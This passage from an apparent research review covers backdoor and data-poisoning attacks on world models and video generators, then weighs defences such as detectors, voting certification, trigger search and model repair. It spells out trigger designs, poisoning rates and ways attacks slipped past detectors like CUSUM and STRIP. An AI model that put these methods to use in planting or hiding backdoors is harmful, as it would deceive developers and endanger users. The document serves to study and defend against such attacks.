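Another world model, r2Dreamer, was much harder to attack. It generated a believable future even when its starting picture was pure noise, so its predictions did not collapse as the attack requires. The team had to add a term that exploits the model's estimate of each state's value, and it poisoned 25% of the data. The average distance between the agent's action and the attacker's then fell from 0.49 to 0.08 on one task and from 1.41 to 0.51 on another.

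Both attacks depend on precise changes to pixels. Video sites compress uploads, and developers often resize them, which might destroy these changes. The team does not report testing this. It used fairly large changes and expects later attacks to be harder to see.

### TrojanWorld: an attacker who runs the training

The attack in *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) requires far more than control of the training data. It assumes an attacker who trains a world model and then distributes it for others to use. This attacker also controls the loss that training minimises and the method for updating the weights, but does not change the agent's decision module, which turns the model's predictions into actions.

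The trigger is a magenta sphere that appears in the scene but does not touch anything. Starting from a clean model, the attacker continues training with the loss

L = L_normal + L_clean + L_trigger + 0.5 L_after.

The first term is the model's usual loss. L_clean penalises any change in the agent's decisions when no sphere has appeared. L_trigger measures how far the agent is from choosing the attacker's action while the sphere is visible, and L_after measures the same thing after the sphere disappears. To reduce the last two terms, the software runs the fixed decision module, compares its output with the attacker's target, and works backwards to find which weights in the world model to change. Someone who only uploads recordings cannot add such terms to a developer's loss.

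Experience with the sphere made up 30% of the data in this stage. Huang and colleagues tested three agents on simulated control tasks, showing the sphere for about 16% of each episode. The table gives averages for two of the tasks. An error of 0 means the agent did exactly what the attacker wanted.

| Agent | Error with sphere, clean model | Error with sphere, poisoned model | Error after sphere disappears, poisoned model | Return lost |
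|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.957 | 0.030 | 0.138 | 45% |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.952 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 47% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.883 | 0.217 | 0.866 | 18% |

The sphere's influence persisted in the memory that DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer carry from one moment to the next. TD-MPC2 soon recovered because it makes new plans from a few recent frames. But it lost 99.8% of its return on one task when the sphere stayed in view for the whole episode. Without the sphere, the poisoned agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance.

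The backdoor's persistence depended on the attacker's control of the loss. When the team removed the loss term L_after in a test of DreamerV3, the error after the sphere disappeared rose from 0.008 to 0.799, while the error with the sphere in view hardly changed. Poisoned data alone might therefore produce a weaker backdoor, but the team did not test that.

Some of the reported failures may be due to chance or distraction. Each condition covered only ten episodes per task, and the clean R2-Dreamer's success rate also fell by 20% to 25% in two groups of tasks when the sphere appeared. All the tests took place in simulation, without the changes in lighting that a real camera would record.

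Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, gave the attacker less control over the finished agent. The attacker again supplies a poisoned world model, but the victim uses it to train a new agent on clean data, or for planning. In the version for trained agents, the trigger moves the model into a particular internal state that also occurs in normal training. From there, the model predicts that the attacker's action is safe and that any other action leads to a bad state that is hard to escape. The victim's agent therefore learns to take the attacker's action without encountering the trigger in training. In the strongest settings, the attack controlled every step at which the trigger was present, while the agents kept at least about 75% of their success on clean tasks.

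These two attacks are a concern for developers who build on other people's models, but they are not evidence that users could achieve the same result by uploading files.

### Freezing an interactive world

The experiment closest to a virtual world used an interactive video model, which shows a scene as the user moves through it. In *BadAction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model built on Wan2.1, the video generator that the Game2World team also used. They trained it on first-person clips of people exploring places, each with a record of the camera's movement.

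The trigger was a sequence of four movements: straight ahead, a left turn, straight ahead, and a right turn. In the poisoned clips, the researchers wrote this sequence into the record of movements and froze the video from that point on. After training, the model followed the user's controls as usual until someone made those four movements. Then the picture froze and stopped responding to the controls.

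The attack succeeded in 91.0% of tests. An automatic measure counted a video as frozen if its frames changed no more than those of the stillest of 100 ordinary videos. Versions of the attack that required a word in the prompt or a pattern in the opening picture, in addition to the movements, succeeded in 80% to 85% of tests.

This attacker needs more than the ability to upload clips. The researchers poisoned 37.5% of a training set of only 100 clips. They also controlled the fine-tuning and weighted errors on the poisoned clips three times as heavily as other errors. Because the training set was so small, the experiment doesn't show how many poisoned clips an attacker would need in a large collection.

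Game players could accidentally activate a trigger made of movements by walking around a corner in a particular way.

### What an ordinary contributor could do

The attacks differ most in how much the attacker has to control.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Material | Amount poisoned | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAAP, by Hu and colleagues | recorded next states; mostly white-box | simulated robots and bodies | up to 500 of 5,000 transitions | return down 25% on dog-run, 4% on cheetah-run |
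| BadDreamer, by Shuai and colleagues | added video sequences only | real driving footage | 5% of sequences | rider vanished in 92.5% of strict tests |
| Altered frames with a written request, by Rathbun and colleagues | video frames; white-box | simulated robot scenes | every tested input | dangerous video in 4% to 42% of tests on average |
| Altered frames with an action, by Rathbun and colleagues | video frames; white-box | simple simulated navigation | 5% of starting pictures | agent learned the attacker's action |
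| TrojanWorld, by Huang and colleagues | the whole training process | simulated control tasks | 30% of data in the attack stage | return down 18% to 47% on two tasks |
| Poisoned model for a new agent, by Riaño and colleagues | the world model before its release | simulated control tasks | victim's own data is clean | full control in the strongest settings |
| BadAction, by Wu and colleagues | data and fine-tuning | first-person exploration video | 37.5% of clips | picture froze in 91.0% of tests |

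BadDreamer is the most relevant to users because its attacker only adds data and does not use the model's weights. A player with editing software could make similar clips, but supplying enough of them would be harder. Poisoning 5% of a fine-tuning set of 100,000 sequences would take 5,000 poisoned sequences. If 30 of every 100 eligible uploads reached the model, as in the earlier example, an attacker would have to submit almost 17,000. A smaller number might be enough, since poisoning 2.5% of the data made the rider vanish in 86.2% of tests. But Shuai and colleagues changed the number and share of poisoned sequences together, so their results do not show whether 1,700 would still work in a much larger dataset.

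SWAAP models an insider or a dishonest data supplier better than it models a player. If a platform's own servers record the state of the game, a player can choose actions but cannot write a false next state into the log. Creators, however, write the scripts that determine what happens in their games. A creator could build a game in which characters really do walk through closed doors that have a red sign beside them. Every record of play would be accurate, so a check for falsified logs would find nothing. A model trained on those records might learn that the rule belongs to that one game, or it might apply the rule wherever a red sign appears. None of these experiments tested which would happen.

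The researchers also did not run their poisoned clips through a pipeline like ABot-World-0's, which checks for overlays, rendering errors and mismatched actions. BadAction's frozen clips would probably fail GameVerse's limit on freezes. BadDreamer's clips would be harder to reject on picture quality, because half the frames are untouched and the edited ones look natural. However, a check for objects that suddenly vanish might flag them.

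Most of the poisoning took place during fine-tuning or further training of an existing model. The largest world model in these tests had 2 billion parameters, and Rathbun and colleagues attacked its inputs instead of its weights. It is still unknown whether a few thousand bad clips could affect a large interactive world model trained from scratch on millions of videos.

Researchers could simulate a user platform much more closely without putting a real one at risk. They could mix edited clips into a collection of real gameplay uploads, run the usual filters, and fine-tune an interactive world model on what remained. They would give the attacker no access to the weights and vary the number of poisoned clips separately from their share of the data. They would also need to test the model on ordinary play as well as on the trigger, to measure how often players would set off the backdoor by chance.

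## Which defences detect or limit malicious contributions?

Developers can act against malicious contributions before they collect data, before they train on it, during training and after the model is finished. Checking files at upload takes few resources, but developers don't yet know what a model will learn from them. Testing the finished model can reveal damage, but testers will see only normal behaviour if they never use the input that triggers the malicious behaviour. Quality filters and bot detectors stop some attackers as a side effect, but they aren't designed to detect a clean, well-made clip from a real person that teaches a model something false.

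### Before collection

Liu and colleagues recommend that recordings, maps, captions, 3D assets and generated examples carry a record of their origin. They also advise developers to keep logs, human corrections, simulator output and trusted test data separate until they decide what to use to update a world model. A developer who finds one bad clip can then trace everything else that came from the same account, supplier or generator. Provenance helps less when the source looks trustworthy, because an attacker can take over an account with a five-year history, and an honest creator can upload a file that malware has altered.

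A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the code. If a platform stores the hash of every item its moderators approve, a developer can later check that the training copy is the same file. This check would stop an attacker who buys a lapsed web address and puts a new picture behind an old link, and it would expose a store item whose author replaced it after moderation. It would not detect a file that was poisoned before approval, and it causes false alarms when a website harmlessly recompresses its pictures.

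Waiting before using new uploads gives people time to report problems. On Wikipedia, a delay of even a day would defeat many malicious edits timed to land just before the site is copied. But a delay works only if somebody notices the problem. Players would have no reason to report a poisoned clip that looks normal, so an attacker can upload it early enough to outlast the delay.

A developer can also cap how much each contributor supplies. With a limit of 50 clips per account, an attacker would need at least 100 accounts to place 5,000 poisoned clips in a fine-tuning set of 100,000, the 5% dose from the BadDreamer experiment. An attacker who needs only 250 clips could use five accounts. A fixed cap is safer than a percentage because some attacks need about the same number of items however large the dataset is. A cap of 0.1% per account would allow 100 clips in a set of 100,000 but 10,000 in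 a set of ten million.

Limiting how much data each account contributes would not stop a creator from poisoning the data with a game in which characters can walk through closed doors beside a red sign. Thousands of honest players would produce the misleading records, each staying well below the limit, so the developer would also have to cap each game's contribution. None of the poisoning experiments on world models tested a delay or a cap, so these conclusions are based on calculations.

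### Searching the collected data

In an outlier test, a neural network turns each item into a list of numbers, and software looks for items that lie far from the rest or form a separate cluster. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which describes a backdoor attack on AI agents, notes that such defences need access to the training data. A platform can therefore use them on its users' uploads, but a developer who downloads a finished model cannot.

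Outlier tests flag contributions that look unusual to the network, so they can reject honest ones, such as the only water bear in a collection of 3D animals, and miss poison that looks ordinary. Hu and colleagues plotted the 500 next states that their SWAAP attack had altered alongside the true ones, and the two groups largely overlapped. The plot showed no obvious outliers, though it had only two dimensions and could have hidden a difference.

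Searching for duplicates defeats an attacker who uploads the same file many times, but it is less effective against someone who uses an AI tool to vary each copy. Searching for near-duplicates might still help with poisoned clips made by editing footage. If the dataset also contained the original, the search could find two recordings that were identical except for one monster.

Screening for harmful content has a similar weakness, because a model can learn something harmful from a file that contains nothing objectionable. Liu and colleagues advise developers who use generated examples to check whether the events in them obey physical and safety rules, because a poisoned generator can produce predictions of what happens next that look good but are false.

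A developer who already has a trusted world model can compare its predictions with new transitions. The gap is

x = ‖s′ − M₀(s, a)‖,

where s′ is the recorded next state and M₀(s, a) is the trusted model's prediction. If the model predicts that a closed door will stop the character and the record shows the character in the doorway, the gap is large. This test assumes that the trusted model is clean and fairly accurate. It will also flag a new kind of door that opens by itself, although learning about such things is the reason for collecting new data.

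SWAAP's alterations hardly changed the average gap. On humanoid-walk, the gap was 9.0% of the size of the predicted state with and without poison. On cheetah-run, it rose from 2.8% to 3.4%.

### Adding up small errors

A single gap may be too small to stand out, but several in a row may not be. Hu and colleagues therefore tried a running-sum detector called CUSUM, which calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − κ).

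Here xₜ is the gap at step t, m is the median gap in clean recordings, and κ is an allowance for normal variation. A recording's score is the highest total it reaches. Suppose m is 5 centimetres and κ is 1 centimetre. Gaps of 5, 9, 9, 9 and 5 centimetres give totals of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 8, so the score is 9. Gaps of 4, 7, 5, 6 and 4 centimetres give a score of 1.

The researchers chose the threshold using clean recordings, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They also measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned recording scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

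| Task | Weight on concealment (α) | AUC | Poisoned recordings caught | Clean recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| humanoid-walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| humanoid-walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

On push, the detector flagged 20 of 50 aggressively poisoned recordings. With the stealthy setting from the main experiments, it flagged 4 of 50 poisoned recordings and 3 of 50 clean ones, which is close to guessing. Humanoid-walk had only ten recordings of each kind, so a single recording changes a detection rate there by 10 percentage points.

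The detector fails because it measures only the size of the errors. SWAAP keeps its alterations about as large as the model's normal errors, and the direction of those alterations causes the harm.

A better detector might check whether the errors in similar situations all point in one direction. An unpoisoned model can also make consistent errors, so this test would not be perfect. Hu and colleagues did not adapt their detectors to the attack, and they say stronger ones might work, so their results show only that a standard test can miss this poison.

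### Rare poison and false alarms

When poison is rare, even a much better detector would flag mostly clean files. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million files are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean files. It would flag 900 poisoned files and 99,990 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged files would be poisoned. Reviewing all 100,890 at a minute each would take a moderator about 1,680 hours. At CUSUM's rates against the stealthy poison on push, the detector would flag about 600,000 files and catch 80 poisoned ones.

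The developer could instead delete everything that the better detector flags. This would remove only 1% of the clean data and leave 100 poisoned files. That could be enough to stop an attack like the one by Souly and colleagues, which failed with 100 poisoned documents. But if the detector flags surprising events, the deleted clean files would include many of the deaths, portals and unusual objects that a model has few other chances to learn about.

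A second detector with the same accuracy would narrow the flagged files down to about 1,810, of which 810 would be poisoned. That would be far easier to review, but the two detectors together would miss 190 poisoned files instead of 100. These figures hold only if the detectors' mistakes are independent, and two detectors that both measure the size of prediction errors would tend to be wrong about the same files.

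Provenance records can help more by narrowing the search. If a developer uses them to single out a group of accounts that supplied 2,000 files, half of them poisoned, the original detector would flag 900 poisoned files and only ten clean ones.

### Reducing the influence of surprising records

Some defences let suspicious data into training but limit its effect on the model. World models often learn by minimising squared error, so a record's pull on the model grows with its error. A record that is off by ten units pulls ten times as hard as one that is off by one. A robust loss, such as the Huber loss, stops this pull from growing once the error passes a chosen threshold. If the threshold is one unit, the two records pull equally hard.

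This limits the damage from wildly false records, but SWAAP's small alterations would keep their full influence. It would also reduce the influence of true but rare events. For example, if most characters cross a shaky bridge and a few fall, the model would have large errors on the falls, so those records would count for less.

Trimming discards the records with the largest errors. Hu and colleagues tested the TRIM method on the humanoid-walk task, using it to discard a fifth of the transitions. Poisoning alone had cut the agent's average return from 866 to 521, and adding TRIM cut it further, to 183. In a cruder attack, the researchers copied a harmful model's predictions straight into the data, and adding TRIM lowered the return from 727 to 599.

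Hu and colleagues suspect that the poisoned transitions cause TRIM to remove clean ones. The poisoned transitions have errors of ordinary size, so TRIM tends to keep them. It discards the clean transitions with the largest errors, which are the ones the model still has most to learn from.

The clean transitions that TRIM removed would probably have corrected the model where it was weakest, and their loss probably explains more of the damage than the change in the poisoned share. If TRIM removed 1,000 clean transitions from a set of 5,000 and kept all 500 poisoned ones, the poisoned share would rise from 10% to 12.5%. In a separate test without TRIM, poisoning 30% of the data still left a return of 242. However, scores varied by more than 300 points between episodes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

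### A guarantee from voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that limits the effect of poisoned data without having to detect it. A developer uses a hash of each training item to assign it to one of many groups, trains a separate classifier on each group, and has the classifiers vote on new inputs. Each item belongs to only one group, so adding or removing it can change at most one vote.

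Suppose that 1,000 classifiers judge whether an uploaded object is suitable for children, and that they vote 620 to 380 in favour. If an attacker changes 119 votes, the result is 501 to 499 and the decision stands. If the attacker changes 120, the vote is tied. The rule in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) awards a tie to whichever label comes first in a fixed order, which might be the wrong one. In general, if the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the decision is safe against at least

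⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2⌋

added or removed items, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 620 and 380, this gives 119. The guarantee holds whatever the items contain and however cleverly the attacker designed them.

An edit to an existing item can affect two classifiers, because the hash depends on the item's contents and the edited version may move to a different group. In the worst case, the guarantee therefore covers 59 edits rather than 119. Exact copies all have the same hash and end up in the same group, so a thousand copies of one poisoned door could change only one vote.

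The guarantee covers far fewer inserted images when the task is difficult. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the results for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs, they could do so against only nine. Using more groups adds votes, but each classifier then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes, especially when the images are hard to classify.

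*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by reusing each item in several classifiers according to a fixed plan, which improves the guarantee. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger would have no effect on a model trained without the poison.

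Voting suits classification because the classifiers choose from a short list of labels. If 1,000 generators each drew a wooden door, they would probably draw 1,000 different doors, and no design would have a majority. Averaging them would produce a blur. For a single number, such as how far a character will jump, the median prediction could replace the vote. But if a developer took the median of every pixel in a predicted frame, the result might be a frame that no model had predicted.

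The groups would also be very small. Dividing Cube's 1.5 million objects among 1,000 generators would leave each with 1,500. Dividing Genie's 30,000 hours of filtered video among 1,000 models would leave each with 30 hours. The developer would then have to run all 1,000 models for every frame.

A more realistic use would be to protect the classifiers that decide what enters a training set. Agents that choose from a few actions could also vote on each move, but the guarantee for a whole sequence of moves would be only as strong as its closest vote.

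### Searching for a hidden trigger

Ordinary tests of a finished model may not reveal a backdoor. Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned world models with seven clean ones on how well they reconstructed and predicted images without the backdoor's trigger. Three of the four poisoned models fell within the clean models' normal range on every measure. This fits the argument in Wang and colleagues' survey that accurate predictions do not by themselves show that a system is safe.

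A developer can instead search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model always choose a particular label. If one label needs an unusually small change, the model may contain a backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* notes that such searches assume a small pattern and a fixed target. A world model may have no labels, so researchers have to adapt the method.

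Huang and colleagues adapted the Neural Cleanse defence to their TrojanWorld attack, but the defence had almost no effect. On the task they tested, the trigger reduced the poisoned agent's return by 50.3% without the defence and 50.4% with it.

Riaño and colleagues had partial success with another search method, DECREE. Their version looks for a small change that makes many different pictures produce nearly the same internal state, as their backdoor does. When they gave it the attacker's chosen state, it clearly separated poisoned models, which scored 0.51 to 0.89, from clean ones, which scored 0.03 to 0.20. A real developer would not know that state. Without it, poisoned models scored 0.66 to 0.95 and clean ones 0.28 to 0.95, so no threshold could reliably separate them.

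Searching pictures would also miss a trigger made of movements, like the one that froze the video in the BadAction experiment. A developer could look for this kind of trigger by trying every short sequence, since eight possible movements give only 4,096 sequences of four. But the number grows quickly with longer sequences, and the trigger might work only if each movement lasted the right length of time.

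### Checking inputs while the model runs

Another approach is to check each new input for the trigger. A method called STRIP blends the input with several clean pictures and tests whether the model's response stays the same. The response should vary between blends if the picture is ordinary, but a strong trigger keeps producing the same one.

Riaño and colleagues applied STRIP to an agent that plans with a world model. It detected a red-patch trigger perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but scored only 0.72 for a faint-noise trigger. When they compared the model's internal states instead of the planned actions, both scores were 1.00. They then trained a version of the attack to lose its effect when blended, and the AUC fell to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The trigger still hijacked 96% of the episodes in which it appeared.

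The version that compared actions needed nine rounds of planning at each step instead of one, which would be too slow for many games. Even with a perfect detector, an agent would still have to decide what to do after an alarm. A game character might be able to stand still for a moment, but this would not help in the middle of a jump.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a detector that learns how a picture normally emerges from noise and flags prompts that lead to abnormal changes. It then locates the backdoor trigger by replacing words in the prompt with others that carry little meaning. The method might transfer to video generators, since many of them also start from noise, but the paper concerns still images.

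### Repairing a poisoned model

If a developer suspects a backdoor but cannot find it, further training on clean data may weaken it. Pruning may also help, by removing parts of the network that do little on clean inputs and might store the backdoor. Riaño and colleagues tried several repairs on a model that an agent used to plan the movements of a simulated arm.

| Repair | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Triggered steps close to the attacker's action |
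|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 10.6% | 95.0% |
| Further training on clean data | 81% | 8% | 39.2% |
| Pruning 10% of units, then clean training | 82% | 7% | 38.7% |
| Pruning the 80% of units most sensitive to disturbance | 32% | 16% | 23.1% |
| Training the model to imitate a cleaned copy | 67% | 5% | 27.2% |

The repairs made the agent follow the attacker's chosen action less often, but it still failed at its task in most episodes when the trigger appeared. The attacker would lose precise control but could still sabotage the agent. The heaviest pruning also ruined the agent's normal performance.

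Agents trained on the poisoned model's predictions were harder to repair. After moderate training of the world model on clean data, a new agent still took the attacker's action at every step where the trigger appeared. Much more aggressive training removed the backdoor, but the agent's normal return fell from about 950 to 670.

Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Pruning 15% of the units reduced the loss caused by their trigger from 50% of the return to 28%, and the attack persisted less strongly after the trigger disappeared. While the trigger was in view, the agent still did almost exactly what the attacker wanted. Another defence, SHINE, cut the agent's normal return by a third and left the attack intact.

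Attackers who controlled the world model's training planted these backdoors. A backdoor that users planted through uploads alone might be weaker and easier to remove, but these experiments did not test that. The results are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues found no standard benchmark for a world model's predictions under attack, and researchers who study whether backdoors survive further training each use their own set-up.

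*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that enough further training will always work against a backdoor, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model.

### Tracing a fault to its source

After a model fails, data attribution can help a developer find the cause by estimating how much each training item contributed to a particular output. Measuring this directly would require removing each item in turn, retraining the model and comparing the results, which is impractical for millions of items. Most methods therefore compare gradients, the directions in which different examples push the model's weights. If a training clip and the faulty output push the weights in nearly the same direction, training on the clip probably made that output more likely.

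*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Motive. Gradients from a whole video mostly reflect objects and backgrounds, so Motive tracks the movement of each part of the picture and gives more weight to the parts that move. It also corrects for clip length, because without this correction longer clips mostly ranked higher, with a correlation of 0.78 between score and length.

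To save storage, Motive compresses each gradient to 512 numbers, which gives rankings that had a correlation of about 0.75 with those from full gradients. Motive also calculates gradients at one level of noise instead of averaging over many, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.66 with those from ten levels. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) explains that stable rankings take a lot of computation because of the random noise used in training. A developer could therefore trust Motive to list suspect contributions, but not to rank them exactly.

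Wu and colleagues used the method to select the 10% of clips with the most influence on the kinds of motion they wanted, then fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 on those clips.

| Training data | Score for amount of motion |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.6 |
| Random 10% of clips | 41.3 |
| All clips | 42.0 |
| 10% chosen by influence, without motion weighting | 43.8 |
| 10% chosen by Motive | 47.6 |

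People who compared videos preferred Motive's model to the original in 74.1% of cases. They preferred Motive's model to the one trained on all the clips in 53.1% of cases, and preferred the one trained on all the clips in 32.1%. These results are good evidence that the ranking is related to what the model learns from each clip. The main experiments did not include deliberate poisoning.

Motive might work well against an attack like BadDreamer. If a developer noticed a rider disappearing and used that video as the query, the poisoned clips should rank high, because they all train the model to produce the same false event. Motive would suit BadAction's frozen video less well, because it gives little weight to parts of a clip that do not move. In either case, attribution can start only after someone has triggered the backdoor and noticed the failure.

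The computation required is another obstacle. According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing to trace a finished model's outputs usually requires one or two extra passes through all the training data, which often takes more computation than the fine-tuning did. *Traceprop* describes a way to save the necessary information during training instead, but the developer has to turn this on before knowing whether there will be anything to investigate.

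Attribution scores can also be wrong. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) shows that errors arise when the formula does not match how the developer trained the model, for instance because it assumes a different method for updating the weights. Developers usually cannot tell how large the error is. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) examines a more exact method, which follows every update in a training run, and finds that its calculations can overflow across thousands of steps. Even when the calculations produce usable scores, researchers have to retrain the model to check them.

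To investigate a suspected attack, the developer could retrain once without the highest-ranked clips and once without the same number of randomly chosen clips. If the fault disappears only in the first case, the highest-ranked clips probably caused it.

### Retraining and rollback

The quickest remedy is to roll back to an earlier version of the model. This requires the developer to have kept that version and to know when poisoned data first entered training. Suppose an attacker uploads poisoned clips in March, the developer first trains on them in April, and players discover the fault in September. The March model is safe, but going back to it loses five months of improvements.

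Retraining without the suspicious clips keeps most of those improvements, but it takes longer, costs more and depends on finding enough of the poisoned clips. It also requires an exact list of what went into each version, since a developer who keeps only the latest state of a changing collection cannot reproduce the earlier training set. A routine schedule, such as Roblox's 365-day limit for updating models after a creator withdraws an item, would be too slow a response to an attack.

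Replacing the model does not remove what it has already produced, such as poisoned doors that creators have put into their games. Origin labels would help developers find these doors, unless creators had changed them and uploaded them as new objects. Liu and colleagues recommend continuing to test systems after an attack ends, to see whether corrupted data still affects them, and measuring how long detection and recovery take.

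## What harm can corrupted training data cause?

Bad data does harm only if a false record reaches the training set and changes the model, and that change affects something the model produces or decides and gets past any later checks. Four such paths could lead to people being harmed: an unsafe object appears in a children's game, a moderation system punishes the wrong player, a robot or vehicle behaves dangerously, or an unsafe system passes its tests. Evidence supports some steps on each path, but the final step to harm is mostly an inference.

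### Unsafe content on a platform for children

Harmful material has entered large training sets before. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a web dataset that developers had used to train well-known image generators. Other organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. The Open3DLab crawl showed how adult 3D models can reach a developer by mistake, although Roblox says it trained nothing on them.

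Experiments with image generators have changed what a model draws for an ordinary word. No published experiment appears to have made a 3D generator produce a sexual or hateful object in response to an innocent request, so the possibility is inferred from the work on images.

Little is publicly known about unsafe output from Roblox's own generator. PCGamesN's *Roblox brings 4D creation tools to its open-source AI model* mentions one player who claimed to have generated the Twin Towers. The claim is unverified, and such a result would not require bad training data, because any generator that has learned skyscrapers can probably make two plain towers. They become offensive when a player puts a plane beside them to mock the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cleaning the training set cannot prevent this, because each part is harmless, so the platform has to check the request or the finished scene.

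Roblox says in a report to California's attorney general that it reviews creators' assets, text and voice before publication. Human moderators may look at items that the automated systems pass, and software blocks new uploads of anything the company has already removed. Review before publication would not by itself stop an object that a player generates during a game.

Roblox built a language model called RoGuard 1.0 as a safeguard that checks generated text but not shapes. It judges both the user's request and the generated answer, so it can stop an unsafe answer to a harmless question. Roblox reports that RoGuard beat several competing safeguards on standard tests and on the company's own set of 2,873 examples. That set covers 25 kinds of violation, with an average of about 115 examples each, which is too few to measure rare failures of any one kind. Roblox's staff wrote all the examples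 while trying to break the system, so the result is weaker evidence of how well RoGuard handles real players' slang and misspellings.

A second check on the output can greatly reduce the harm from a faulty generator. If 160 of the 160,000 objects that players made during early access to 4D generation had been unsafe, a filter that caught 95% of the unsafe ones would have let through 8. The filter would do worse if it had learned from the same mistaken captions as the generator. If those captions described an adult figure as "a standing woman", for example, the filter could miss the object for the same reason that the generator made it. Roblox (2025) acknowledges in its privacy policy that its filters for chat and other public posts "aren't 100% effective".

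### Moderation models that learn from false reports

Since June 2024, Roblox's terms have allowed it to train safety and moderation models on published user content. Many other platforms may have similar terms. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, lists this type of clause at 277 of 352 platforms in *User content may be used for filter training* (2026). But the category is loose, and its examples include a clause about advertising from the software company Notion.

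Some people organise to file false reports. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members had sent hundreds or even thousands of false complaints about government critics, hoping to get them removed from Facebook. The network attacked moderation decisions, but the case isn't evidence that the complaints changed a model.

False reports could corrupt a moderation model if its developer used reports as training labels. Suppose that 10,000 chat messages mention a small group of builders, and 50 of those messages break the rules. A rival group uses 400 accounts, each of which reports a different harmless message. If ordinary users report all 50 real violations, a developer who treats every report as correct will label 450 messages as violations, and 89% of those labels will be wrong. The model may learn to treat the builders' name as a sign of abuse. If moderators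 check the reports first and wrongly uphold 5% of the false ones, only 20 wrong labels will remain.

Manipulated chat can also train a model to miss insults. A group that uses an innocent word as a code for an insult could fill ordinary conversations with that word, so that the model learns to classify it as harmless. Mistaken moderation decisions can cause harm too. Roblox's software blocks new uploads of removed items, so a creator cannot simply re-upload an item that moderators removed by mistake. If the mistaken removal then became a training label, a model might start rejecting similar items by other creators.

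In a laboratory experiment, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered a pre-trained language model so that the toxicity classifiers built on it would pass toxic comments containing rare trigger words. That attacker supplies the starting model and so has far more control than a user. No published study appears to have measured how coordinated reports change a moderation model on a live platform, so the claim that they can corrupt one is still an inference. The risk also depends on the developer's choice of training data. Roblox trained the first RoGuard model only on synthetic and open-source examples, so false reports by its users could not have poisoned it directly.

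### From game clips to robots and cars

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a driving simulator built on Genie 3, the predecessor of Google DeepMind's current world model. After further training, the model can produce lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses) as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. They can also create events that a car will almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

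According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo's driving system trains on unusual cases in Genie 3 simulations. Waymo's announcement is less specific about training, saying that the simulations prepare the system for rare situations and provide a stricter safety benchmark.

It is not known whether players' videos had any part in this. Waymo says only that Genie 3 learned from an extremely large and diverse set of videos. The first Genie learned from recordings of platform games, so it would not be surprising if Genie 3 also learned from gameplay. Even if it did, that would not show that a flawed upload had affected a car.

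General Intuition, a New York company that develops agents and world models, trains them on clips from its sister company Medal, where players upload recordings of their games. Takahashi (2026) reports in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* that Medal is on track to receive three billion videos a year. General Intuition's chief executive, Pim de Witte, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Takahashi that the company sees more accidents in simulation on any given day than happen in the US.

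Accounts differ on how Medal's gameplay clips are labeled. The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) says the labels record exactly which button a player presses and when. Medal says they are descriptions such as "Player moved forward", not raw key presses. Both could be true if software turns the key presses into descriptions. But if a player pushes against a closed door, a description based only on movement would miss the attempt. Medal lets users opt out and promises to remove their past data, but deleting clips does not change a model already trained on them.

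General Intuition treats the agent as its product and the world model as the "gym" where the agent trains, according to i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act*. In June, the company was still testing world models for this purpose. By November, it had opened its models to a limited group of partners in games, simulation and robotics, according to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*. PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026) reports the company's claim that its models can also handle autonomy in the real world.

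Silicon Canals reports on a demonstration in which a model that had been trained entirely on games controlled a four-legged robot after fine-tuning on eight minutes of real robot data. The robot, which had only a front camera, moved through an office where people were walking around. This is evidence that skills learned in games can transfer to a robot. Bad habits might transfer too, and eight minutes of real data offers few chances to correct them.

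Games could teach a model such habits without any attacker. Players crash on purpose, and in many games a car bounces off a wall undamaged. Recordings of crashes can help a model learn what causes them, but may also teach it that crashes have few consequences. In General Intuition's model, walls stayed solid when a TechCrunch reporter walked straight into them, according to i-SCOOP. A brief test like this would not reveal an exception that depends on a rare trigger.

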